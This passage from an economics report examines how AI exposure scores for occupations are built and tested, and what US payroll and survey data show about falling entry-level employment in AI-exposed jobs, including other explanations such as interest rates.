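Eloundou and colleagues separately rated how fully a language model could automate each task. The first row uses this rating, which Steele and Cruz preferred for their comparison. Across individual tasks, its correlation with β is about 0.94.

### How far the rankings agree

The methods start from very different material and put different occupations at the top, but their full rankings are often similar. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement) between the scores of Felten and his colleagues and the GPT-4 version of β. The correlation between β and the Copilot score is 0.73.

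Webb's score ranks occupations differently from the others. A British index described in *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) has a rank correlation of 0.80 with Felten's score and about 0.75 with β, but only 0.31 with Webb's. Steele and Cruz suggest that inventors patent robots and scientific instruments more readily than software built on a language model, which would explain why Webb's top occupations include treatment plant operators.

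The scores also differ in how closely they track pay. Exposure rises strongly with salary in Felten's score, but Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between exposure and wages when they weighted occupations by employment. They think some of the difference is because earlier studies didn't use those weights.

Agreement between scores doesn't prove that they are right, because the people and models doing the rating could make the same mistakes about AI. Comparing the scores with how people actually use AI is a better test. Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of the tasks people used Claude for were ones that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible in 2023, so the ratings identified the broad area where people would use AI.

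Among tasks that β rates as feasible, the ratings are much less informative. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) tested whether a score ranks tasks that people use Claude for above tasks they don't. If we pick one feasible task of each kind at random, β ranks the one with observed use higher about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Newer ratings from a group of seven models rank it higher 64% to 67% of the time.

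### Scores from 2023

Economists still use the 2023 scores to study employment in 2026. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the scores spread into policy research, often without the original authors' warnings about them. Models in early 2023 could answer a question or draft a document, but current agents can also browse the web, use office software and carry out long tasks, so they can do some work that once required extra software.

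Even so, the ranking of occupations has changed fairly little. When Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again, under a rubric that assumes a 2026 agent, the rank correlation with the old scores was 0.91 across occupations. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.80 between β and a 2026 rating, but it compares only occupations that mainly involve mental work. This restriction removes easy distinctions, such as that between office workers and bricklayers, that help any two scores agree.

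Scores for individual occupations changed a lot. In the version of the new index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match Claude use, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. A study of court reporters or paralegals alone could reach very different conclusions depending on which year's scores it used.

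The number of exposed workers is far less stable than the ranking. It depends heavily on the weight given to E2 tasks. Eloundou and colleagues chose 0.5, but no data can show whether that is correct, because the weight is a judgment about how much to count software that might not exist yet. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations with exposure above 0.5 under different weights.

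| Weight on E2 tasks | 2023 scores | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 scores, raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the number of exposed workers almost sixfold, even though AI is the same in both rows. Headline figures for how many million jobs are exposed therefore depend mostly on a choice someone made when building the score.

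Updating the scores doesn't necessarily raise them, even though AI has improved. The average task score fell from 0.35 in 2023 to 0.31 in the new ratings. The models used for the new ratings were given information about each workplace and told to break every task into parts, which made them more likely to account for physical work and other obstacles. Without that material, the same models' ratings averaged 0.47. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) found a similar shift, with more tasks rated as unexposed, and warns against reading it as a sign that AI has become less capable.

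### When AI models do the rating

Using a newer model to apply the old rubric creates another problem. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and the same tasks to three newer models. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed while Google's Gemini put them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*

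Estimates of job loss depend on which model rates the tasks. Yin and colleagues ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with each model's scores, and the estimated effect on individual workers varied 2.4-fold. For counties, the estimated effect was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores but positive and not significant with another's.

The disagreement may come more from the rubric than from the models, perhaps because it is hard to judge whether an imagined piece of software would halve the time a task takes. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a different rubric, which rates how feasible it would be for AI to learn each task through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Scores from its main model had correlations of about 0.97 with those from two others, although models that agree can still all be wrong about the job.

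### Do the task lists keep up with jobs?

If AI changes what accountants do, a score based on an old list of their tasks won't reflect the change. But Lund and colleagues count 12 quarterly updates to O\*NET since 2023, in which its staff added, dropped or re-rated tasks.

So far the updates have made almost no difference to scores. *Execution and Evaluation* measures how much of each occupation consists of producing work, as opposed to checking it. When that measure was rebuilt with the May 2026 version of O\*NET, the new scores had a correlation of 0.996 with those based on the older task descriptions. This is reassuring if jobs have hardly changed, but the correlation could also be this high if jobs had changed and O\*NET's surveys had not yet caught up.

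The lists also leave out how tasks connect. The museum officer might notice from a teacher's email that a visit clashes with school exams, then change the schedule before anyone asks. O\*NET would list the emailing and the scheduling separately. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis would be largely invalid if a list of tasks didn't represent an occupation properly.

### Whose conversations?

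Scores based on observed use don't require guessing what AI can do, but they depend on who uses the product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compared Claude's users with the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of employment but 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business use. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

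Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of conversations matters by rebuilding Massenkoff and McCrory's score from ten sets of them, some from Claude and some from Copilot. They kept the task ratings, employment data and statistical method the same. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9, and it reversed direction when they switched from Claude's consumer product to its business product. When they reweighted the conversations to match the US workforce, the effect shrank by 93% for Claude and 42% for Copilot, and only the Copilot estimate remained statistically significant.

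Their correction is incomplete because it adjusts only for which occupations use AI, and can't adjust for differences within an occupation. Accountants who use Claude, for example, may have different duties from those who don't. Tomlinson and colleagues instead reduced the problem by treating every activity above a threshold equally. This stops a few very common uses from dominating the score, but makes it depend heavily on where they set the threshold.

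A more basic problem with using these data to look for displacement is that conversations mostly show people using AI in jobs they still have. If a call center replaces its staff with a product based on another company's model, Claude's records won't show the change. A low score could mean that AI can't do the work, that people haven't started using it, or that they use a different AI system.

### Delegating a task and losing a job

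Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between AI that replaces people and AI that makes them more productive. A translator and a surgeon could have the same exposure score, even if AI translated documents without the translator but only wrote up the surgeon's notes. For this reason, Liu, Wang and Yu scored substitution separately in their study of job postings.

The Anthropic Economic Index tries to separate replacement from assistance by looking at how people use Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over the whole task, perhaps with small corrections, and as augmentation if the user is learning, checking their own work or developing something with Claude step by step. Steele and Cruz report that in August 2025, automation made up about 40% of use in Claude's consumer product and 70% of use through the interface businesses use to build Claude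 into their software.

Payroll data give this distinction some support. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI mostly to automate work. But a programmer who delegates a whole function to Claude may use the time saved to write another, and a company whose staff use AI collaboratively may still decide it needs fewer of them. Tomlinson and colleagues call it a mistake to assume that occupations will lose jobs where AI performs the work and gain them where it assists.

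### Why job loss need not rise in proportion to exposure

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why job losses may not rise in proportion to exposure. If an occupation with 30% exposure loses 3% of its jobs, one with 60% exposure may not lose 6%. Expecting 6% seems reasonable because most exposure scores add up tasks as though each were independent.

They model production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, with the person checking only the final output. They call such a run of steps a chain. A data scientist, for example, might define the question, let AI find the data, analyze it and draft a report, then check the report and present it.

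Suppose a job has five steps that each take an hour by hand, and AI can do three of them. Checking takes 20 minutes, however many steps the AI has just done. If the output is wrong, the AI starts again and the person checks again. If AI gets each step right with probability p, the average checking time for a chain of n steps is:

20 minutes ÷ pⁿ

| Chance AI gets a step right | Three steps in a chain, one check | Three steps checked separately |
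|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 67 minutes |

If the AI gets each step right 50% of the time, chaining takes longer than checking each step, because the AI rarely gets all three right in a row. The person therefore checks each one, and the job takes four hours instead of five. At 90%, chaining cuts the job to less than two and a half hours. But chaining is possible only if the three steps are next to each other. If steps that need a person come between them, the job takes more than three hours even at 90%.

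The share of exposed steps is 60% in every case, but the time saved is 20%, 38% or 51%. The way people work also changes suddenly. In this example, once AI gets about 58% of steps right, chaining becomes quicker and nobody looks at the first two steps. In the full model, firms also choose how to divide work between employees. Small improvements in AI can have little effect for a while and then make a very different arrangement cheaper. Job losses might therefore come late and all at once, even if AI improves steadily.

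Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for chaining in real occupations. They combined Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings with data on Claude use, and had a GPT model order each occupation's tasks. The tasks people used Claude for tended to be adjacent in that order. Among equally exposed occupations, people used AI for fewer of the exposed tasks when those tasks were more scattered. However, the task order is a model's estimate, and the study measures AI use, not employment.

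Whether time savings become job losses still depends on demand, and on whether employees can move to other tasks.

### What happened to the jobs once thought at risk?

The current scores are too new to judge by their long-run results, but enough time has passed to check older ones. The most famous are from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

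Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O\*NET measures of skills that were hard to automate, including persuasion, originality and finger dexterity. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and they called anything above 70% high risk. The 47% is the share of workers in those high-risk occupations. Frey and Osborne estimated what would become technically possible and did not forecast how many jobs would be lost.

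Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that people with the same job title do different work. Suppose an economy has 1,000 bookkeepers and the occupation has a 90% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne would count all 1,000 as high risk. But if 750 of them spend much of their time advising clients, perhaps only the other 250 are at high risk.

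Arntz and her colleagues used a survey of what individual workers do to estimate that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), they calculated 38% when they ignored differences between workers in the same occupation and 9% when they included them. This drop exaggerates how much safer the jobs are, because a job whose risk falls from 75% to 65% leaves the high-risk group but is still fairly easy to automate.

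In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, an OECD study of 21 countries, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) used later estimates of automation risk that built on Frey and Osborne's approach. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. High-risk occupations were therefore about 10% smaller than if they had kept pace with low-risk ones (1.06 ÷ 1.18 = 0.90). Total employment grew in every country, and grew more in countries where a larger share of jobs had been at risk.

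This is the best evidence that such scores can rank occupations usefully. It doesn't show that automation caused the slower growth, since many of the same occupations may have been growing slowly before 2012. In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, written for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel (2022) looked at occupations often cited as at risk from AI and robots. He found little sign that job losses had sped up compared with earlier trends. His study came out before ChatGPT, so it tests predictions about older technology.

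Even a good ranking of occupations can become inaccurate when the technology changes. Frey and Osborne's scores are highest for low-paid work, while most newer scores are higher for well-paid work. Frey and Osborne treated creativity and social skills as obstacles to automation, which was sensible in 2013. Steele and Cruz point out that teaching and advising are now among the more common uses of Claude, though Claude mostly assists the person doing the job.

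### The offshoring forecast

Economists had already built similar scores for offshoring, the movement of work to other countries. Blinder (2009), in *How many US jobs might be offshorable?*, scored occupations by whether someone abroad could do the work. A programmer can send code over the internet, but a child-care worker has to be with the child. He estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were potentially offshorable.

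*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) revisited these scores ten years later. According to Massenkoff and McCrory's summary, most of the vulnerable jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. The number of jobs that could move was therefore a very poor guide to the number that would, though Blinder may still have been right about which work could move, since he, like Frey and Osborne, was estimating what could happen. Whether work moves also depends on wages abroad, the cost of coordinating it and what customers will accept. The scores measured none of these, and AI exposure scores leave out similar factors.

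### Testing the AI scores

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their score with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. β had no such relationship with the projections. But these projections are themselves forecasts, and the government's past forecasts of occupational growth, though right about direction, have added little beyond what existing trends would predict. Yin and Ogut also found that reweighting Claude's users to match the workforce removes 45% of the relationship between observed exposure and projected growth.

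Future comparisons between the Copilot scores and the Bureau's projections could be even less useful. Tomlinson and colleagues say the Bureau has begun using the scores in its own categories of AI exposure. If those categories influence later projections, the projections will agree with the scores partly because the scores helped shape them.

Predicting actual unemployment is a harder test of the scores. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Frank and others, which found that no single score predicted an occupation's risk of unemployment well and that some scores pointed in opposite directions. A weighted combination of five scores explained about 30% of the differences in risk between occupations. This suggests that the scores contain some information, but a combination can fit past unemployment without predicting future losses from AI. Exposed occupations also differ from others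 in education and pay, which affect unemployment regardless of AI.

We can't tell from these tests when AI will displace workers, and the scores weren't designed to predict it. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly made no prediction about how quickly companies would develop or adopt the technology. A task gets the same E2 label whether the software it needs is released next month or in 20 years.

Observed exposure can rise over time even if AI isn't reaching more of the work. If Claude's coverage of computing tasks rose from 33% towards the 94% that language models could speed up, AI might be reaching more of the work, but programmers might also have switched to Claude from another company's product, or the way of measuring coverage might have changed. Anthropic (2026) introduced a higher sampling rate and a new classifier in its June report, so two readings from the same company may not be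 comparable.

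## What do payroll records show?

US payroll records show no general loss of jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, but young workers' employment in these occupations has fallen well behind that in less exposed ones. In records from the payroll company ADP, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace. Government records show a similar decline by industry, but a large government survey shows a much smaller one, so it is unclear how well ADP's figures represent the whole country.

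Payroll records count the people firms pay. They exclude advertised jobs that employers don't intend to fill, and they don't depend on survey respondents knowing how their colleagues use AI. But the records contain nothing about AI, so economists have to combine them with scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, and they can't tell from payroll alone why employment fell.

### From job titles to exposure groups

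Brynjolfsson and colleagues released the best-known payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025 and revised it in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The researchers kept only firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that firms joining or leaving ADP would not be counted as changes in employment. They also limited the sample to full-time workers under 70, which left between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

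ADP uses more than 7,000 standardized job titles, such as "search engine optimization specialist", and matches each one to an official occupation. The researchers ranked the occupations by β, the exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues, and divided them into five groups. The most exposed group includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers, and the least exposed group includes cleaners, plumbers and construction laborers.

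In the public version of the data, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly, the exposure groups have equal numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In November 2022, the most exposed group had 38% of the workers and the least exposed had 6%.

### The 19% shortfall

Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

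Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three, which gives the 19% shortfall (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10).

Young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up about 7% of the sample in November 2022, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. That is roughly 4% of the sample, so the shortfall amounts to about 0.9% of its jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in the most exposed ones.

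Older workers in the same occupations did much better. At ages 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. If demand for what these occupations produce had collapsed, employers would probably have needed fewer experienced workers too.

Workers aged 26 to 30, just above the youngest group, may show a smaller gap. Their employment growth was seven percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In a smaller sample of firms with records going back to 2018, the difference was five points and not statistically significant. We should expect some gap at these ages if employers have been hiring fewer young people. Someone who was 24 in November 2022 was 27 or 28 by June 2026, so a drop in hiring at younger ages would later reduce employment in this group.

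The decline among young workers extends beyond a few large occupations. Early-career employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but in only about 30% of the most exposed. In the most exposed group, it fell in every region of the country, by between about 7% in the South and 21% in the West. It fell most in the states where people use Anthropic's Claude most relative to the size of the labor force. This is consistent with an effect of AI, although those states may differ in other ways that affect young workers' employment.

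Since November 2022, young women's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 4.5% a year, compared with 2.5% for young men, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. But women's employment also grew more slowly than men's in the least exposed occupations. The Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to the kinds of jobs women do, since 44% of women in the sample work in the most exposed occupations, compared with 32% of men.

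### Fewer hires, not more departures

To find out how employment fell, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a firm's payroll included a worker who had not been on it the month before, and a separation whenever a worker disappeared from it. They divided each 12-month total by the number of workers a year earlier.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 for American workers at every age and level of exposure to AI. Among young workers, hiring fell more in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, while separations fell at least as much. The employment gap between the two groups therefore comes from reduced hiring.

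This doesn't quite rule out an increase in layoffs, because separations include both layoffs and resignations, and resignations could have fallen by more than layoffs rose. The researchers cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

### Why has pay held steady?

In the ADP records, inflation-adjusted base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. If employers want fewer young workers in exposed occupations, we might expect those workers' pay to fall as well as their employment, but the records show little sign of this.

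Average pay can be misleading when hiring falls, because the young workers who remain have been in their jobs longer and tend to earn more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed at the same firm and people who had just joined one. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed occupations at all ages. Among young new hires, starting pay was not obviously related to exposure.

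Employers are often reluctant to cut salaries, so they may adjust hiring first. AI could also take over the easier parts of some jobs, making the remaining work more skilled and better paid, and the harder parts of others, which could lower their pay. These effects could cancel out on average. The data also cover only base pay, so they would not show cuts to bonuses, commissions or shares. These matter most in well-paid occupations, many of which are highly exposed to AI.

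Steady pay within an occupation doesn't mean that young people's incomes have held up, because the average includes only those who got the jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, grouped new graduates by degree subject. Among those with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because some went into lower-paying sectors. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers the average earnings of computer science graduates but not the average pay of software developers.

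### Where people use AI to automate work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the decline depends on how people use AI. They put three measures from the Anthropic Economic Index into one regression: how much people use Claude for an occupation's work, how much of that use is automation (delegating whole tasks), and how much is augmentation.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose share of automation was one standard deviation above average than in occupations with an average share. The difference was about four points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero above 50. When Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026 replaced the earlier release, the estimate for the youngest workers was eight points.

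The evidence that AI helps employment where it complements workers is weaker. Where augmentation made up a high share of AI use, employment grew about two points more among workers aged 41 to 49 and slightly less than two points more among those over 50, but there was no significant difference among young workers. All of these estimates also depend on data from Claude's users, who are far from typical of the workforce.

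The researchers suggest that AI is a better substitute for what people learn from courses and textbooks than for what they learn on the job. New graduates have mostly the first kind of knowledge. To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model rate how much each of ADP's job titles relies on each kind. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on formal knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on experience. But the result for young workers is no longer significant once the researchers account for how many people in each occupation have degrees, so they can't separate this explanation from other changes affecting graduates.

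### Why the headline went from 13% to 16% to 19%

The first version of the study reported a relative decline of 13%, using data to July 2025 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues). The November 2025 version reported 16%, using data to September. Both figures came from a regression that adjusts for changes at each firm, while the 19% above is a simple comparison. The simple comparison gives 15% on the July 2025 data, so the gap widened by four points over the following 11 months. The headline rise from 13% to 19% overstates the change because it mixes the two methods.

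When measured the same way throughout, the gap does not seem to be widening faster. It grew by about 0.5 points a month from November 2022 to July 2025, and by about 0.4 points a month from then until June 2026, a period in which AI agents improved a great deal.

The regression behind the earlier headlines is:

log(expected employment) = firm-and-group level + firm-and-month effect + group-and-month effect

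The first term accounts for each firm's usual number of young workers in each exposure group. The second removes anything that changes a firm's employment of young workers by the same proportion in every group. The third is the result, which is the extra change in an exposed group compared with the least exposed one.

Suppose an insurer employs 50 young claims clerks and 50 young maintenance workers. If it cuts both groups to 40, the regression attributes the cuts to firm-wide conditions and shows no effect of AI exposure. If it cuts only the clerks to 40, the regression shows a 20% fall in their employment relative to the maintenance workers.

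Comparing more and less exposed workers within the same firm is useful if firms with many exposed workers had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. But it can also remove real displacement from the estimate. A call center where all the young staff answer customers has no young workers in less exposed jobs to compare them with, so the regression leaves it out, even if AI replaces half of them.

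The estimates are also fragile. For the August 2026 version, the researchers improved the matching of ADP's occupations to exposure scores and filled in some missing occupations. The table compares the original results with new ones that use the same rules for including firms. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size.

| Exposure group, ages 22–25 | August 2025 version | August 2026 version |
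|---|---|---|
| Most exposed | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) |
| Second most exposed | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |

The estimate for the most exposed group more than halved and is no longer statistically significant. The extra months of data probably don't explain this, because the simple gap widened during them. Under looser rules that include more small firms, the most exposed group shows a significant fall of 6.8 log points and the second most exposed a fall of 11.3. The results still point to a decline within firms, but it is smaller than the simple comparison suggests and larger in the second most exposed group than in the most exposed one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how well it represents the wider economy.

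### Following the gap each month

At its launch, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries Dashboard covered 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. The dashboard uses firms with five years of continuous records, and the Lab moves this window forward each month. The Lab last updated the dashboard on October 21, 2026.

The set of firms therefore changes slightly with every update, and a small monthly movement may not reflect any change in employment. Toward the end of 2027, the window will also stop covering November 2022, and the Lab will need a longer window or a new baseline.

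The dashboard's recent figures also don't show the gap widening faster. The table shows annual employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25.

| | Most exposed | Least exposed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, average since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% | 5.8 points |
| Women, past year | −5.4% | −3.6% | 1.8 points |
| Men, average since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% | 5.2 points |
| Men, past year | −3.1% | +1.1% | 4.2 points |

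Employment in the most exposed occupations fell slightly faster in the past year than before. But growth in the least exposed occupations weakened more, especially for women, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. The least exposed group is the smallest, so its figures for a single year are probably noisy.

### What government records show by industry

In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) looked for the same pattern in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from administrative records that link workers to their employers. The indicators cover nearly all private employers, including small firms, new firms and firms that later close, so they avoid most of the problems with ADP's sample.

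These records don't include occupations, so Tucker compared combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by how exposed each industry is to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. A few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but higher exposure went with lower early-career employment in most sectors.

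The ten-quarter comparison runs to mid-2025, when the ADP shortfall was 15%. The two figures are reassuringly close, although they are based on slightly different age ranges and different groupings of workers.

When payroll records list workers' industries but not their occupations, it is hard to tell which occupations shrank. Suppose 60% of an industry's young workers are office workers in occupations exposed to AI, and the other 40% are drivers and cleaners. The industry's total employment of young people would fall by 12% if it cut the office workers by 20% and kept everyone else, or if it cut the drivers and cleaners by 30% and kept all the office workers. Industry records can therefore show that young people's employment fell in industries where AI could do more of the work, but not that it fell in the jobs AI could do.

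Tucker found that a drop in hires was the main cause, as in the ADP study. Hires fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is surprisingly early for an effect of AI. Young workers' hiring rate, which is hires divided by employment, had largely recovered by early 2025, but mostly because employment had fallen. In the earlier example of an occupation whose employers cut hires from 400 to 320 a year, the rate drops from 40% to 32% but returns to 40% once employment has shrunk from 1,000 to 800. The number of hires is therefore a safer measure for tracking displacement.

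Results from other sources are mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reviews research that found declines among young workers in exposed occupations in Sweden and the United States. It also reviews studies that found no distinct fall in junior hiring and no rise in unemployment.

### How representative are ADP's firms?

The firms in the ADP study are larger than average, and few have under 10 employees. Manufacturing and wholesale firms are overrepresented, while shops, hotels and restaurants are underrepresented. The sample also has a larger share of workers in occupations exposed to AI than the country does.

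Keeping only firms with unbroken records favors successful ones. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, twice the 3.1% growth in official payroll figures. But when every firm is included, one that switches to another payroll company looks the same as one that closes. With all firms included, ADP employment fell by 3.7%. The gap between more and less exposed young workers looks similar either way, so the choice of firms doesn't seem to cause it.

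Neither version can track workers who move to firms that don't use ADP. If a bank that uses ADP hires fewer young programmers and startups that don't hire them instead, the study records a loss even though the total number of programming jobs hasn't changed.

Job titles are missing for about 30% of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled these gaps where they could, using the last occupation ADP had recorded for the worker or, if there was none, the next one. Missing titles are about equally common at different ages, which is reassuring. The researchers conclude that their method of filling the gaps doesn't drive the findings. Young workers' employment in the most exposed group does fall under every method they tried, but the fall ranges from 7% to 12%, and their preferred method gives the largest.

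This fall may partly result from how missing job titles are filled in. A title recorded in 2024 can fill a gap in 2022, but there is no later title to fill a gap in June 2026, the final month. Using later titles could therefore add more workers to the baseline than to the final month. The same would probably happen in the less exposed groups, so the 19%, which is a ratio between groups, should be less affected than the fall.

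### Why does a national survey show a smaller gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results for 2022 to 2024 against the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau that covers all kinds of employer and records people's ages and occupations. In ADP's payroll records, employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was 13 percentage points lower in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. In the ACS it was only two points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from six points lower to one point higher.

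The table breaks this down by sector. It includes only full-time employees in the ACS, to match ADP more closely. A negative number means employment grew less in the most exposed group.

| Sector | ADP | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
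| Manufacturing, construction and other goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |

The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where much of the work AI can do takes place. Some of this agreement is luck, because the ACS estimate for these sectors could plausibly be anywhere from −7 to −35. But that whole range is negative, so the decline among young white-collar workers is not limited to ADP's customers.

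These services account for 34% of young workers in the ADP sample but only 22% in the ACS. If we weight ADP's sector results by the ACS's sector shares, the overall gap shrinks only from about 13 points to 11. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences within sectors, above all in education, health and public administration.

The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for the 2024 ACS, which altered the weights it uses to scale up survey answers to the whole population. It advises researchers to avoid comparing totals between years where they can, but a study of employment growth has to compare them. When the researchers counted respondents without weights, the ACS gap grew from two points to four. In education, health and public administration, the advantage of the most exposed group fell from 24.5 points to 11.2.

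This leaves about nine points unexplained. ADP's customers may have cut back on young workers more than other employers did, or some young people may have found similar work elsewhere. A graduate who once would have joined a manufacturer's accounts department might now work in a hospital's. That would fit the ACS, which shows exposed jobs growing in education, health and public administration, but the survey doesn't show where those workers would otherwise have gone.

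The comparison stops in 2024, so it can't test the more recent decline. On the same measure, the ADP gap had widened from 13 points to about 20 by mid-2026.

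## Could something other than AI explain the fall in entry-level jobs?

Other causes probably explain part of the fall, especially before 2024. Demand for workers in exposed occupations began to weaken in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and few firms used AI in 2023. Economists have blamed higher interest rates, a general lack of hiring, remote work, worse education during the pandemic and a change in US tax law. None of these clearly accounts for the whole decline, which has continued into 2026. But the main estimate halves when researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, which weakens the case for AI more than any other result.

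That estimate comes from ADP's payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The 19% shortfall is based on a larger set of firms and a different grouping of occupations. The 18-point estimate uses only firms with records going back to 2018, so its data also cover the years before ChatGPT.

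### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. The risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in groups more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. This advantage grew during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. It shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. If AI were the cause, the risk in exposed groups should have kept rising as AI spread, but it leveled off after ChatGPT's release.

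Unemployment claims are a poor measure of a fall in entry-level hiring, though, because graduates who have never had a job often can't claim. So the same researchers also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 made up a smaller share of people starting jobs highly exposed to AI than earlier classes had at the same stage, and this decline began before ChatGPT came out. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a weaker market for graduates in general.

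The ADP records also show an earlier decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose to about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020. It was back at that level by November 2022 and has since fallen about 17 points below it.

A correction after the pandemic boom should have stopped at the old level, so it can't easily explain the last 17 points of the fall. But in these figures, the decline didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release either. It averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 (13 points in total) and about 0.40 from then until June 2026 (17 points). If AI caused the second part, it must have taken over just as the post-pandemic correction ended, and at about the same pace. That's possible, but a single cause that began before ChatGPT and persisted would also fit.

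### Interest rates

In March 2022, the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate increases in four decades. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that these increases are the main reason entry-level jobs declined. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products.

Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. For example, a software company that relies on investors' money to grow may stop hiring when that money becomes expensive.

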